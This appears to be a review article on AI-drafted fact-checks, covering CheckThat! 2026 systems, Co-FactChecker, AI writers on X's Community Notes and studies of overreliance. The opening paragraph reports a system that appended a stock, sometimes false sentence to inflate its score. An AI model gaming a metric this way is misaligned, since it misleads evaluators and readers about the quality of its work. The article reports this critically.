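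Truong and Tian (2026), in *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026*, came third with 0.428. Their evidence coverage was 0.902, compared with the baseline's 0.329, but their entailment score was no better. Part of the gain came from a stock sentence at the end of the article, which Truong and Tian acknowledge adding to raise the score. It listed sources that "were consulted but could not be accessed", including pages that the program had opened but set aside because the text had too little in common with the claim, so the sentence would sometimes be false in a published fact-check.

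Hasan, Anik and colleagues (2026), in *SourceMinds at CheckThat! 2026*, made a more serious attempt to check the citations. After a model wrote the article, a second program looked for evidence behind each uncited sentence and removed redundant links. Citation precision rose to 0.337 from the baseline's 0.223, but the entailment score was 0.245, below the baseline's 0.298. They concluded that "local grounding does not imply global alignment", meaning that every sentence can have a good source while the article as a whole still fails to make the expert's argument. Length probably accounts for some of the difference, because their system wrote 250 to 450 words while the experts' articles averaged 2,105, so the draft had no room for much of what the experts wrote.

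### Three true sentences

A draft can pass every check against its sources and still mislead. Suppose a model writes this about the minister's claim:

> The minister said that unemployment has halved since the government took office. The statistical office put the rate at 10% in March 2024. By March 2026, the rate was 5%.

The minister did say it, and both figures are in the official table. But the government took office in March 2023, when the rate was 6%. The rate rose to 10% in a recession the following year and then came down. Unemployment has fallen by a sixth since the government took office, so the claim is false, though most readers of the draft would think it was true.

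All three sentences have support, so FactScore would be 100%, and the citations would be perfect. Evidence coverage would also be complete, because the draft cites the table containing the 6% for its other figures. An entailment score might reveal the gap if an expert's article mentioned the 6%, but a newsroom checking a new claim has no such article to compare against.

A reviewer who only follows the links will find nothing wrong, but the draft is missing the rate for the month the government took office. It helps to list what a complete answer needs before reading the draft. Checking this claim requires both that rate and the latest one.

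### Editing the reasoning with Co-FactChecker

Once a reviewer has found the missing figure, the model has to use it. Sahnan, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *CO-FACTCHECKER*, propose that the fact-checker's feedback should change the model's written reasoning directly. Applied to the unemployment claim, their system would work like this:

1. A model writes search queries and collects documents.
2. A second model, the verifier, reasons in numbered steps and then gives a label and a short explanation. Its steps might be that the rate was 10% in March 2024, that it is now 5%, and that it has therefore halved. The label is "true".
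3. The fact-checker reads the steps and writes, "Start from March 2023, when the government took office. The rate was 6%."
4. A small model, the editor, turns the feedback into edits. It can delete a step, correct a step, or add guidance at the end. Here it would replace the 10% with 6%, delete the conclusion and add a reminder to compare the right months. For corrections and guidance, it drafts several versions and another model picks the best.
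5. The system discards the old label and explanation. The verifier continues from the edited steps, works out that the rate has fallen by a sixth, and changes the label to "false".

The fact-checker can accept the result or give more feedback.

In an ordinary chat, the fact-checker would send the same correction as a new message. Sahnan, Dutta and colleagues object that the wrong step then stays in the conversation, where it can still influence the model. They found that models in long chats failed to apply some of the feedback or stopped following the instruction to give a verdict. Each reply also contained new reasoning, so the user had to piece together the full argument from several replies.

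They also offer a proof. Let L* be the lowest expected error the model can reach once the wrong step is gone. They assume that leaving the step in place adds at least some amount β, which is greater than zero:

error after chat ≥ L* + β > L*

Chat can only add text, so no message, however informative, can bring the error down to L*. An edit can delete the step, so it may reach L*. This result depends on the assumption that the model cannot fully disregard a step after the user has pointed out the mistake. If it can, β is zero and editing loses its advantage. The proof also concerns the best possible edit, and the editor may choose a worse one.

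In the main comparison, GPT-4o mini stood in for the fact-checker. It had access to the published fact-check, so its feedback drew on the right answer. Each system got up to three rounds. The table shows each system's F1 score for choosing the right label.

| Collection | Model alone | Chat | Co-FactChecker |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExClaim, 987 claims | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| AmbiguousSnopes, 172 claims | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.32 |

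Feedback clearly helped. It is less certain that editing is better than chat, because the 95% confidence intervals for editing's four-point lead include zero on both ExClaim (−0.04 to 0.12) and AmbiguousSnopes (−0.001 to 0.14). The lead shrank to two points when a 70-billion-parameter model replaced the 32-billion one, so the choice between editing and chat may matter less as models improve. All the scores are low, partly because the systems had to choose between close labels such as "mostly false" and "mixture".

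Co-FactChecker produced better reasoning than chat did. On ExClaim, its steps had an entailment score of 0.36 when compared with the professional article, while the reasoning in the last chat reply scored 0.23. But that reply contained only part of the argument, and the score rose to 0.32 when the researchers joined and summarised the reasoning from all the chat replies.

Two professional fact-checkers and three researchers also tried both systems, on claims from a pool of 14. Overall they preferred Co-FactChecker and found that it took less effort. One participant who was used to chatbots found chat easier. Another found that the editor had misinterpreted the feedback, and that the reasoning was then hard to correct. The five gave an average rating of 3.3 out of 5 when asked whether this kind of collaboration would speed up fact-checking.

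Participants noticed that in both systems the model treated the documents it had found as all the available evidence. Co-FactChecker does not search again after feedback, so if its search had missed the 6% figure in the unemployment example, the fact-checker would have had to find it. Sahnan, Dutta and colleagues plan to add a search that responds to feedback.

### Should AI draft what fact-checkers publish?

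Full Fact uses AI to find claims and match repeated ones, but News Machines reports that it does not use AI to write anything for publication, because the text would itself need fact-checking. Its journalists write every article, and their colleagues review and edit it. Full Fact knows the technology well, as its senior data scientist, David Corney, is one of the researchers behind QRAFT.

The experts who rated QRAFT's articles had a similar objection. They told Sahnan, Corney and colleagues that they check any fact-check against its sources, and that one written by AI needs even closer scrutiny. A complete draft therefore saved them little time, though it gave them ideas for how to structure their own. One expert had seen models invent arguments and web addresses to justify a verdict. Only 1.3% of QRAFT's citations were to pages outside the evidence it had received. Software can now easily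 detect invented addresses, but a weak argument that cites real pages takes much longer to find.

Writing may also be part of the checking. A journalist who has to write "since the government took office" needs to know when that was, and will probably look up the rate for that month. Someone editing a fluent draft has less reason to look it up. A few of the researchers' safeguards address this weakness. Hasan and colleagues, for example, told their model to report any conflict between the evidence and the verdict it had received rather than explain it away.

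Supporters of AI drafting can reply that review is much faster when every sentence links to the passage behind it, because an editor can compare the two without searching. Suppose a 50-sentence article would take three hours to write without AI. At a minute and a half per sentence, checking an AI draft takes 75 minutes and saves 105. But if the editor also has to read around each passage to see what the model left out, at four minutes per sentence, the check takes 200 minutes, which is 20 minutes longer than writing the article.

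These figures are invented, and Sahnan, Corney and colleagues asked their experts for opinions but did not time them. Still, the calculation suggests that the answer depends on who did the research. A fact-checker who has spent two days on a claim already knows the sources and can see at once that the 6% is missing. An editor who gets both the evidence and the article from a model has to repeat much of the research to notice the omission. Better models will make fewer mistakes, but the editor still can't know which drafts contain them without checking.

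The stakes also depend on what is being drafted. On X, AI programs already draft short notes, which appear only if volunteers rate them well. A reviewer can quickly find an error in a two-sentence summary of the organisation's own article, because there is only one document to compare it with. A full article on a new claim has no such reference text, and readers will treat its argument as the organisation's own.

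The experts were more interested in a system they could steer while it was writing. The fact-checker would set the outline and correct the model's reasoning before the model produced a full draft. For the unemployment claim, the outline might contain the 6% starting rate, the recession, the current 5% and the verdict "false". The fact-checker could then check the finished text against those four points.

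## Community Notes: AI drafts judged by human raters

AI programs have been drafting corrections to posts on X since September 2025, and volunteers decide which ones the public sees. Community Notes is the largest working case of AI writing that humans approve or reject. A note is much shorter than a fact-checking article, with a limit of 280 characters in X's developer documentation, and it must link to a source. A note on the minister's claim might say that unemployment was 6% when the government took office and is 5% now, with a link to the official table.

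Volunteers rate each proposed note "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful", and the scoring algorithm converts these ratings to 1, 0.5 and 0. The note may then get the status "helpful" or "not helpful", but most notes stay at "needs more ratings".

### From ratings to a score

Under a majority vote, the political camp with more raters could decide what appears. The algorithm instead tries to predict every rating from four terms:

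predicted rating = overall mean + rater intercept + note intercept + rater factor × note factor

The overall mean is the same for every rating. The rater intercept is high for people who rate most notes helpful, so another helpful rating from them counts for little. The rater factor places each person on a scale that the algorithm learns from past ratings, with people who usually disagree far apart. In practice the scale largely matches politics, with negative values on the left, although nobody labels raters as left or right. The note factor measures how strongly a note appeals to one end of that scale. The note intercept is the support that remains after accounting for the other terms, and it must be high enough for the note to get helpful status.

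The algorithm chooses these values together, so as to minimise:

Σ (actual rating − predicted rating)² + a × (sum of squared intercepts) + b × (sum of squared factors)

The penalties a and b keep values near zero unless the ratings justify larger ones. Because a is larger than b, the algorithm attributes support for a note to the raters' viewpoints where it can, and raises the note intercept only for support that viewpoints cannot explain.

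Suppose two volunteers write notes on the minister's claim. Note A says the minister is "lying again", and note B gives the two official rates. The overall mean is 0.3, every rater intercept is 0, and a note needs an intercept of 0.4 to appear. Critics of the government have a rater factor of −1 and supporters have +1. Ignoring the penalties, the algorithm would arrive at these values:

| | Critics who rate it helpful | Supporters who rate it helpful | Helpful overall | Note intercept | Note factor |
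|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 90 of 90 | 0 of 10 | 90% | 0.2 | −0.5 |
| Note B | 40 of 50 | 40 of 50 | 80% | 0.5 | 0 |

For note A, the formula predicts 0.3 + 0 + 0.2 + (−1 × −0.5) = 1 for critics and 0.3 + 0 + 0.2 + (1 × −0.5) = 0 for supporters, which matches their ratings exactly. Note A stays hidden even though it has more support (90%) than note B (80%), which appears. Note A's intercept would stay at 0.2 even if critics added a thousand more helpful ratings.

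The algorithm measures agreement between people who usually disagree. It doesn't check notes against the official table, so a false note that both sides liked would score as highly as a true one.

### Entry checks, feeds and quotas

To register an AI writer, a developer needs an X account with a verified phone number and email address that is not already a Community Notes contributor. The writer must then pass three checks on its 50 most recent trial notes, as Miller and colleagues explain:

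- At least 95% of the notes must have links that work.
- At least 98% must pass a classifier that looks for harassment and abuse.
- Enough of them must score well on ClaimOpinion, a small language model trained on past ratings, which estimates whether a note addresses the post's claim without adding opinion. At least 30% must score higher than the weakest fifth of past helpful notes, and no more than 30% may score as low as the weakest twentieth.

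None of these checks tests whether a note is true or whether the linked page supports it, and some developers add their own. The bot in nathanpmyoung's *World's First AI Community Note* uses one model to search the web and another to write the note, then opens the cited page to see whether its text supports the note. The journalism institute behind Poynter's *Watching a bot attempt to fact-check* lets the public follow its AI writer's work day by day. There are few such outside projects. Of 65 accounts that had started the entry process, 32 published a note for rating and 19 were still active.

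AI writers choose posts from the four feeds that X fills with posts its users have questioned. A writer starts with the smallest. To use a larger one, it needs at least 100 notes, a hit rate of at least 5%, and a "not helpful" rate of at most 10%. The hit rate also determines how many notes it may submit each day:

hit rate = (helpful notes − not helpful notes) / all notes

| Hit rate | Notes allowed per day |
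|---|---|
| 5% | 15 |
| 10% | 50 |
| 15% | 200 |
| 20% or more | 500 |

A writer with 30 helpful, 10 unhelpful and 160 undecided notes has a hit rate of (30 − 10) / 200 = 10%, which allows it 50 notes a day. If the 10 unhelpful notes had stayed undecided, the rate would be 15% and the quota 200. New writers start with a quota of 10, and a writer's quota drops to 2 if raters judge 8 of its last 10 decided notes unhelpful.

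These standards are demanding. Among human-written notes that have a verdict or at least ten ratings, 10.4% are rated helpful and 9.0% not helpful. The hit rate is the difference between the two, 1.4%. An AI writer with that record could submit about five notes a day.

The quota also gives developers a reason to avoid political disputes. When X calculates the hit rate over the past two weeks, it leaves out undecided notes with fewer than ten ratings, so a writer does not lose quota when few people see a post. But an undecided note with 60 ratings split along party lines counts against the writer.

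### Inside the Community Writer

X's own program, the Community Writer, is by far the largest user of this interface. It handles a post in five stages:

1. **Selection.** The Notable Post Model estimates how likely each post is to earn a helpful note, and the program starts with the most promising ones.
2. **Drafting.** Two versions of Grok search the web and X for evidence. One of them, CN Grok, has had extra training on what people found helpful in past notes, and it also receives sources that users suggested when they requested a note. The program collects up to three drafts from each model, and ClaimOpinion picks the best of each set.
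3. **Rejection.** One AI judge predicts whether raters will find the note helpful. Another compares it with the program's 100 latest successes and 100 latest failures. For posts with images or video, a third compares screenshots of the post and the cited pages. If a note says that a video is old, the source has to show the same video.
4. **Revision.** If a note has not become helpful after one hour, and again after three, the program researches the post afresh. A further judge blocks the new version unless it differs meaningfully from the original.
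5. **Deletion.** Every 60 seconds, a statistical model checks the incoming ratings, grouped by the raters' position on the viewpoint scale, and deletes notes that are unlikely to succeed. It can do this after only three ratings.

Miller and colleagues report results for 2–29 June 2026. The table shows the number of posts at each stage, and a post can appear in more than one row.

| Attempt | Posts with a draft | Posts with a submitted note | Posts where the note became helpful |
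|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt | 195,504 | 37,570 | 3,501 |
| Second attempt, when the first produced no note | 8,353 | 1,117 | 58 |
| Revision of a submitted note | 35,993 | 1,363 | 78 |

Volunteers saw the results of only about one in six of these attempts, because software had rejected the rest. Revision added little, as almost 36,000 attempts produced only 78 successes.

Over the same four weeks, the Community Writer produced 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that reached helpful status, but received only 22% of the ratings. Its share of ratings was low partly because volunteers cannot rate a note after it is deleted. The deletion model uses only ratings, so it can remove an accurate note that the first few raters disliked.

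Miller and colleagues belong to X's Community Notes team, so they were evaluating their own product. Outsiders can check most of the counts, because X publishes the notes and ratings, but the team's interpretations are less certain. For example, no human writer proposed a note for 42% of the posts that had a helpful note. The team takes this as a sign that people saw the AI note, found it good enough and chose not to write another, but some of them may never have seen the post. The team also acknowledges that it did not adjust for differences in budget or in the feeds that AI writers use.

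### Less often helpful, but better rated

*AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* independently compares AI and human notes on the same posts. Li and Bakker, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, ran their own AI writer from November 2025 to January 2026. Grok-4-fast gathered evidence, and GPT-5-mini decided whether to write a note and drafted it. The program published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts, and people wrote 1,332 on those posts. Together the notes received 108,169 ratings from 42,521 raters.

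The AI notes reached helpful status less often than the human notes (13.07% vs. 18.02%), but raters also rejected them less often (1.12% vs. 4.13%). A larger share of the AI notes therefore stayed undecided.

Timing explains much of this. A person can write a note as soon as a misleading post appears, but during the study AI writers could see a post only after enough users had flagged it. On posts that had both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came before the AI one. Earlier notes have longer to collect ratings and get a more prominent position. The median human note had 51 ratings and the median AI note had 22.

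Fewer ratings mean a lower score, even if raters like both notes equally. The penalty on the note intercept stays the same size however many ratings arrive, so it matters most when there are few. If the other terms are held fixed:

note intercept = d × n / (n + p)

Here d is the average support that raters' viewpoints do not explain, n is the number of ratings and p is the strength of the penalty. If d is 0.47 and p is 5, a value invented for this example, a note with 51 ratings scores 0.43 and a note with 22 scores 0.38. If the threshold is 0.4, only the first note appears, although raters thought equally well of both.

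To remove this difference, Li and Bakker kept only the ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, which left 13,721 ratings of 1,674 notes, and ran the scoring algorithm again. All the notes on a post now had the same raters, and the AI notes scored higher, averaging 0.21 against 0.18 for the human notes. With so few ratings left, hardly any notes reached helpful status (2.40% of AI notes and 1.89% of human ones), and the difference between these two rates could be due to chance.

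The AI notes have a real but modest advantage. When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on the same post, the two ratings were equal 71.0% of the time. The AI note did better in 15.8% of these comparisons and the human note in 13.2%.

It also depends on who is rating. Li and Bakker's main statistical model used all the ratings, on the scale from 0 to 1. For a rater with factor f, it puts the AI notes' lead at:

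0.104 − 0.087f − 0.190f²

A rater in the middle (f = 0) would rate an AI note about 0.10 higher than a human-written one. The difference is still 0.10 at −0.5, on the left, but only 0.01 at +0.5, on the right, and it becomes negative further right. On average, the AI notes did better among left-leaning, neutral and right-leaning raters, but apparently not among those furthest to the right.

Raters can also tick reasons for their ratings. They praised the AI notes for good sources more often than the human notes (58.2% against 51.2%) and criticised them less often as argumentative or biased (15.4% against 22.3%). But critics marked the AI notes as incorrect about as often as the human ones (24.0% against 22.6%). The AI writer's lead seems to come from sourcing and tone, and there is no sign in the ratings that its notes were more accurate.

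### R Street's seven months

R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes* appears to contradict the finding that AI notes reach helpful status less often than human notes. The R Street Institute, an American think tank, analysed all notes from September 2025 to March 2026. Twenty-four AI writers produced 31,464 of them (7.4%). Of these AI notes, 18.0% reached helpful status, compared with 8.9% of human notes.

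However, the AI and human notes that R Street compared were on different posts. AI writers work on posts that users have already questioned, while people can write about anything, and many spend their time labelling cryptocurrency scams. On the posts in Li and Bakker's study, 18.02% of human notes were rated helpful, about twice R Street's figure for human notes in general. Much of the AI writers' lead may therefore come from working on posts where notes are more likely to be rated helpful.

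R Street also calculated how often notes succeeded once they had a verdict:

verdict success rate = helpful notes / (helpful notes + not helpful notes)

AI notes scored 88.8% and human notes 68.5%. Li and Bakker's figures give about 92% and 81% for notes on the same posts, so AI notes still lead, but by about half as much. The measure leaves out undecided notes, including those that X holds back because their support comes mainly from one political side. A writer can also raise its score by deleting notes before they fail.

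R Street estimated that another 6,193 AI notes would be rated helpful if volunteers reviewed the 7,040 notes that had too few ratings. This assumes that these notes are as good as the ones that got a verdict. Volunteers choose what to rate, and they may pass over a note because it is weak or because the post it addresses hardly matters.

R Street and Li and Bakker both identify unnecessary notes as the AI writers' main weakness. This was the most common objection to AI notes in R Street's data, accounting for 50.6% of the "not helpful" ratings. One note correctly explained where a meme character came from, although the post was a joke. Another correctly pointed out that a public figure was at a conference in Germany, which had nothing to do with the post's point. If each rating took a minute and a half, as R Street assumes, volunteers spent about 6,900 hours judging AI notes unnecessary.

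Developers can reduce this problem. R Street reports that nathanpmyoung's bot wrote too many poor notes at first but improved after it got a stronger filter for satire and rhetoric.

### Drafts that people can change

In most of these cases, raters can accept or reject an AI note but cannot edit it. In February 2026 X introduced Collaborative Notes, which let raters suggest changes. An experienced note writer flags a post and Grok drafts a note. Contributors rate the draft and can add suggestions in their own words. Grok then either revises the note or leaves it unchanged.

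*How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 19,146 note versions written up to 5 May 2026, on 10,600 posts. About 40% of the suggestions challenged a claim, 21% concerned whether the post needed a note at all, and 16% asked for more context. Almost 5% objected to the use of AI. Nearly half of the suggestions contained nothing verifiable.

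Grok adopted 37.7% of the suggestions that criticised a source and 31.3% of those about wording or format, but only 1.2% of those that expressed a value judgement. For the unemployment note, "This link goes to a newspaper, use the official table" would have a fair chance of being adopted, while "This government is a disgrace" would have almost none.

The notes improved with human suggestions. Final versions scored higher than first drafts on average, and notes that went through seven or more versions gained the most. Many notes got worse before they got better. Changes based on suggestions from people at the political extremes brought smaller gains. These links between suggestions and improvement are based on 285 revisions and do not prove that a particular suggestion caused the gain.

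Despite the improvement, only 1.8% of collaborative notes reached helpful status, compared with 14.1% of notes by AI alone and 9.0% of notes by people alone. Part of this gap could come from counting every version as a separate note, but even if each helpful note belonged to a different post, only about 3.3% of posts would have one.

A shortage of ratings is a more likely cause than bad editing. The median collaborative note had five raters across all its versions, compared with 12 for AI notes and 23 for human ones, and a note effectively needs ten ratings to be rated helpful. X treats each version as a new note, so every revision restarts the count. Only 40.9% of the people who rated a first version also rated the second. De and colleagues suggest carrying over some information from earlier ratings and reminding raters to return.

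The posts may also have been harder, since 76.5% of those with a collaborative note had no other proposed note. The low success rate is therefore weak evidence against human editing itself. A newsroom where the same editor reads every version would not need a new group of raters each time.

### Fluent notes with the wrong source

Raters have stopped some obvious AI errors. CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) describes a draft that said Donald Trump's presidency had ended in January 2021, although he was serving a second term. Volunteer raters voted against showing it.

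A rejected note can still spread, because raters can see drafts before the public does. In October 2025 an AI writer wrongly claimed that an MSNBC clip of a protest in Boston was from 2017. The note never got helpful status, but screenshots of it spread, and Senator Ted Cruz wrote a post based on it, which has since disappeared. The AI writer later acknowledged the mistake.

It is harder to tell how often raters approve a bad note. Wu, Fu and colleagues (2025) examined this in *Beyond the Crowd* using HealthNotes, a collection of human-written notes on health claims. They used GPT-4.1 to check 634 notes with helpful status, first for whether the cited pages were relevant to the post, then for whether the note represented those pages correctly.

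| Result for the 634 helpful notes | Notes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Cited pages not relevant | 68 | 11% |
| Cited pages relevant, but the note misrepresents them | 89 | 14% |
| Passes both checks | 477 | 75% |

In one case, a post claimed that the American Heart Association had warned of irreversible heart conditions in 90% of vaccinated people. The note cited a page from the association about general heart disease risks, which did not mention COVID-19 vaccines. Two human experts read the 89 notes that GPT-4.1 had flagged as misrepresenting their sources and sorted the errors into unsupported claims, misreadings and overstated conclusions.

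Wu and colleagues conclude that raters often mistake fluent writing for factual accuracy. The approved notes with bad citations are good evidence that many raters do not check sources closely. The evidence that fluency caused the mistakes is weaker, because the study did not compare well-written and badly written versions of the same note. Some raters may have already known that the post was false and approved the note without opening the link.

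A note can also be true even if its source doesn't support it. Miller and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Matthew Allen and others that found 97% of the notes it examined on COVID-19 vaccines entirely accurate. That is compatible with the HealthNotes result, because GPT-4.1 tested whether a note's source supported it. A true note with an irrelevant link still serves readers poorly if they want to verify the correction themselves.

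People wrote the notes in this test, but the weakness matters more for AI drafts, which are usually fluent whether or not they are right. AI can also help address it. Wu and colleagues had OpenAI's o3 find its own evidence and write new notes, and human annotators preferred these to the originals in 87 of 100 pairs. Raters had already rejected half of the originals, which made them easier to beat. The Community Writer's screenshot judge similarly checks sources for posts with images or video.

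### Accurate notes that never appear

The requirement for agreement also keeps some accurate notes from being shown. DiResta, whose AI writer drafts notes about US elections, describes a claim that officials were rigging the count against Spencer Pratt in the Los Angeles mayoral election. A right-wing influencer had posted screenshots of the Associated Press website as the results updated and presented the changing numbers as evidence of fraud. The governor of California, the Associated Press and law enforcement disputed the claim, and fact-checkers quickly wrote about it. Both people and AI programs proposed notes, but none reached helpful status.

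The scoring formula treats such a note like note A, even if its wording is as neutral as note B's. If one camp rates it helpful and the other does not, the algorithm attributes its support to the raters' viewpoints. Better evidence raises the note's score only if it persuades some of the people inclined to believe the rumour.

In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested the algorithm on simulated raters and notes, so they knew which notes were helpful. The algorithm suppressed a substantial fraction of the helpful notes. Real raters may behave differently, but the Los Angeles case suggests that the problem also occurs outside simulations.

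Before the 2026 midterm elections, 93.1% of the false election claims examined by NewsGuard, a company that monitors misinformation, had no visible note, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026). That figure includes both posts for which nobody wrote a note and posts where a note didn't win enough agreement. More AI drafts could help with the first group but not necessarily the second.

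AI writers may still do better than people on divisive subjects. In R Street's data, 15.8% of AI notes on politics were rated helpful, compared with 5.7% of human ones. Neutral wording probably contributes to this, and so does the choice of posts. An AI writer can protect its quota by correcting a false quotation and leaving a disputed vote count alone.

A note's status is therefore a poor label for its accuracy. Helpful status shows that people with different views found the note useful, which is some protection against partisan wording and obvious mistakes. A missing status is even less informative, since raters have never properly considered most undecided notes. Training a model on these labels, as X does with CN Grok, optimizes it for rater approval and only indirectly for accuracy.

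### Who runs the AI writers

When R Street published its analysis, outsiders did not know who operated most of the AI accounts. *Briefing* (DiResta, 2026), written with the publication Indicator, reported in October 2026 that X itself ran the six leading ones. X's team had already released its paper and code by then. In September, those six accounts wrote more than 90% of all AI notes and 55% of all notes with helpful status.

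Miller and colleagues stress that the Community Writer has the same public interface, quotas and scoring algorithm as everyone else's programs. DiResta points to advantages that X still has under these rules. X can use Grok and search its own posts for free, while an outsider has to pay for both. It can also afford to produce about 240,000 drafts in a month for some 3,600 helpful notes. Counting deleted notes, about 9% of its notes end up rated helpful, roughly the same as for other leading AI writers and below some of the most productive human ones. X's dominance therefore seems to come more from scale than from better notes.

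Twitter (now X) created Community Notes partly so that the company would no longer decide what counted as misinformation. Raters still make the final decision on each note, but X now chooses which posts its programs try to correct, which evidence they search for and how they phrase the result. DiResta argues that the company has regained much of the power it gave up.

X also has a stake in which posts its programs correct. Its owner, Elon Musk, helped spread the claims about the Los Angeles count. None of these studies shows that the Community Writer leaves Musk or anyone else uncorrected, and researchers could use the public notes and code to check. Volunteers can also write about posts that X's programs skip. In June, 30% of the posts with a helpful note had no AI proposal.

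## Whether people catch the model's mistakes

Community Notes raters sometimes approve a fluent note whose source doesn't support it. An editor who reviews a model's verdict can make a similar mistake by accepting it when it is wrong, which researchers call overreliance. Underreliance is rejecting the model's answer when it is right. A person and a model achieve complementarity if they do better together than either would alone.

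Suppose a model gives the right verdict on 90 of 100 claims, and a reviewer then goes through all of them.

| | Reviewer accepts the verdict | Reviewer changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Model right (90 claims) | 84 | 6 |
| Model wrong (10 claims) | 6 | 4 |

The reviewer corrects 4 of the model's errors but overturns 6 of its 90 right answers, so the pair ends up with 90 − 6 + 4 = 88 right verdicts. If the reviewer would have scored 80 without help, the pair does better than the reviewer alone but slightly worse than the model alone.

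More generally, let a be the model's accuracy, o the share of its right answers that the reviewer overturns, and c the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects:

pair's accuracy = a × (1 − o) + (1 − a) × c

Review improves on the model only if the reviewer corrects more errors than they introduce. This requires (1 − a) × c > a × o, where a is the model's accuracy, c is the share of its errors the reviewer corrects, and o is the share of its right answers the reviewer overturns. If the model is right 90% of the time, the reviewer must be more than nine times as likely to correct an error as to overturn a right answer. The reviewer in the example corrects 40% of the errors and overturns 6.7% of the right answers, a ratio of only about six. If the model is right 98% of the time, the ratio must exceed 49, and the same reviewer would lower accuracy to about 92%.

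This calculation treats every rejected answer as a new error. In a newsroom, a reviewer who doubts a verdict may do more research before publishing. If that research confirmed the six right answers, the pair would score 94, though the extra work would take some hours.

### Pairs seldom beat the better partner

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People working with AI did better on average than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64), but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). Hedges' g is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, which allows results from different tasks to be compared.

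The result depended on whether the person or the AI was stronger alone. When people alone did better than the AI, the pair usually beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI alone did better, adding a person lowered the score (g = −0.54). In one set of experiments with similar tasks, people scored 81% on bird photographs, the AI 73% and the pair 90%. On fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the pair 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust their own judgement. If so, review will become harder as models improve, because reviewers will more often be the weaker partner.

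Most of these experiments used older kinds of AI, but studies of generative AI, which writes text or makes images, show the same pattern. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) had AI agents find and read such studies, collecting 420 papers by October 2026. Human-AI pairs again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35). Only 171 of the 1,955 measured effects allowed the second comparison.

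Pairs did better in studies where the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. That is encouraging for fact-checking, where a model can search while a person phones a ministry. But those studies may also have differed in other ways, so dividing the work may not have caused the better results. Both analyses also average over very different tasks, and neither gives a figure for fact-checking.

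### Readers who follow a wrong fact-check

Several experiments have tested how ordinary readers respond to AI fact-checks. Readers have a different job from editors, but both have to decide whether to believe the model.

In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2024), DeVerna, Yan and colleagues showed 2,159 people in the United States 40 real political headlines, half of them true. One group said whether they believed each headline, and another said whether they would share it. Within each group, some people saw only the headlines, some also saw fact-checks by humans, some also saw fact-checks by ChatGPT 3.5, and some could choose whether to open ChatGPT's fact-checks.

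The researchers measured discernment, the share of true headlines a person believed minus the share of false ones. Someone who believed 60% of the true headlines and 30% of the false ones would score 30 points. Human fact-checks raised discernment by 18 points (half a standard deviation). ChatGPT's fact-checks lowered it by 4.5 points when people had to see them and by 0.3 points when people could choose whether to see them, but both drops could be due to chance.

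ChatGPT 3.5 recognised 18 of the 20 false headlines but confirmed only 3 of the 20 true ones. It called 4 of them false and was unsure about the other 13. Human fact-checks helped mainly by increasing belief in true headlines, which ChatGPT rarely confirmed. Belief in a true headline fell by 13 points when ChatGPT called it false. Belief in a false headline rose by 9 points when ChatGPT was unsure about it, perhaps because readers took "unsure" as a sign that the story might be true.

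A current model with web search would confirm far more true headlines, so the overall result is a poor guide to AI fact-checks today. The finding on how people respond to wrong advice has held up longer. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) gave 705 Americans chatbots built on GPT-5.1 that searched the live web. Participants rated their trust in each of eight headlines from 1 to 5, questioned a chatbot about it, then rated it again. The chatbots drew on either left-leaning or right-leaning news outlets and, where possible, at least one fact-checking source. They were right between 80% and 91% of the time, depending on the chatbot and the type of headline.

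| Headline | Chatbot's verdict | Change in trust, study 1 | Change in trust, study 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True | False | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False | False | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False | True | +0.45 | +0.27 |

When a headline was true, a chatbot's wrong verdict changed people's trust in it about as much as a correct verdict did. Wrongly endorsing a false headline had less effect, but still raised people's trust in it. Because most verdicts were correct, the chatbots helped people more often than they misled them. The chatbots' political leaning made little difference, even to participants with opposing views.

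People may trust AI and human fact-checkers about equally, according to an experiment led by Penn State researchers and reported in *Users trust AI and human fact-checkers equally, but for different reasons* (McVerry, 2026). The researchers showed 291 people six headlines in simulated social media posts, with labels that attributed the fact-check to AI or to people. Participants thought AI was better at spotting suspicious wording and people were better at comparing evidence from several sources. They also assumed AI was objective but lacked human judgement, and these two beliefs roughly cancelled out. They preferred some explanation to none.

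Trusting the two equally makes sense only if they are equally accurate, which the experiment did not test. The right amount of trust may also depend on the subject. *Balancing Artificial Intelligence and Human Expertise* (2025) examines this in separate online experiments in Korea and the United States, comparing AI-aided and human-assisted fact-checking of hard news, such as politics, and soft news, such as entertainment.

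### Explanations compared with search results

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) studied a task closer to an editor's. Eighty online workers each judged 20 claims that other people had written to be hard to verify. The workers were split into five groups of 16, and each group got different help. The help included explanations from GPT-3.5-turbo, the model then behind ChatGPT, which had read ten Wikipedia passages before writing. The model reached the right verdict on 78% of the claims.

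| Shown with the claim | Workers right when the model was right | Workers right when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% |
| The ten passages | 79% | 54% |
| The model's verdict and explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% |
| The passages, verdict and explanation | 87% | 43% |

Workers who read the explanation scored 74% overall and took one minute per claim, while those who read the passages scored 73% and took two and a half minutes. But when the explanation was wrong, workers who read it were right only 35% of the time, which is worse than guessing and worse than having no help. They spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, so they apparently didn't slow down when something looked suspicious.

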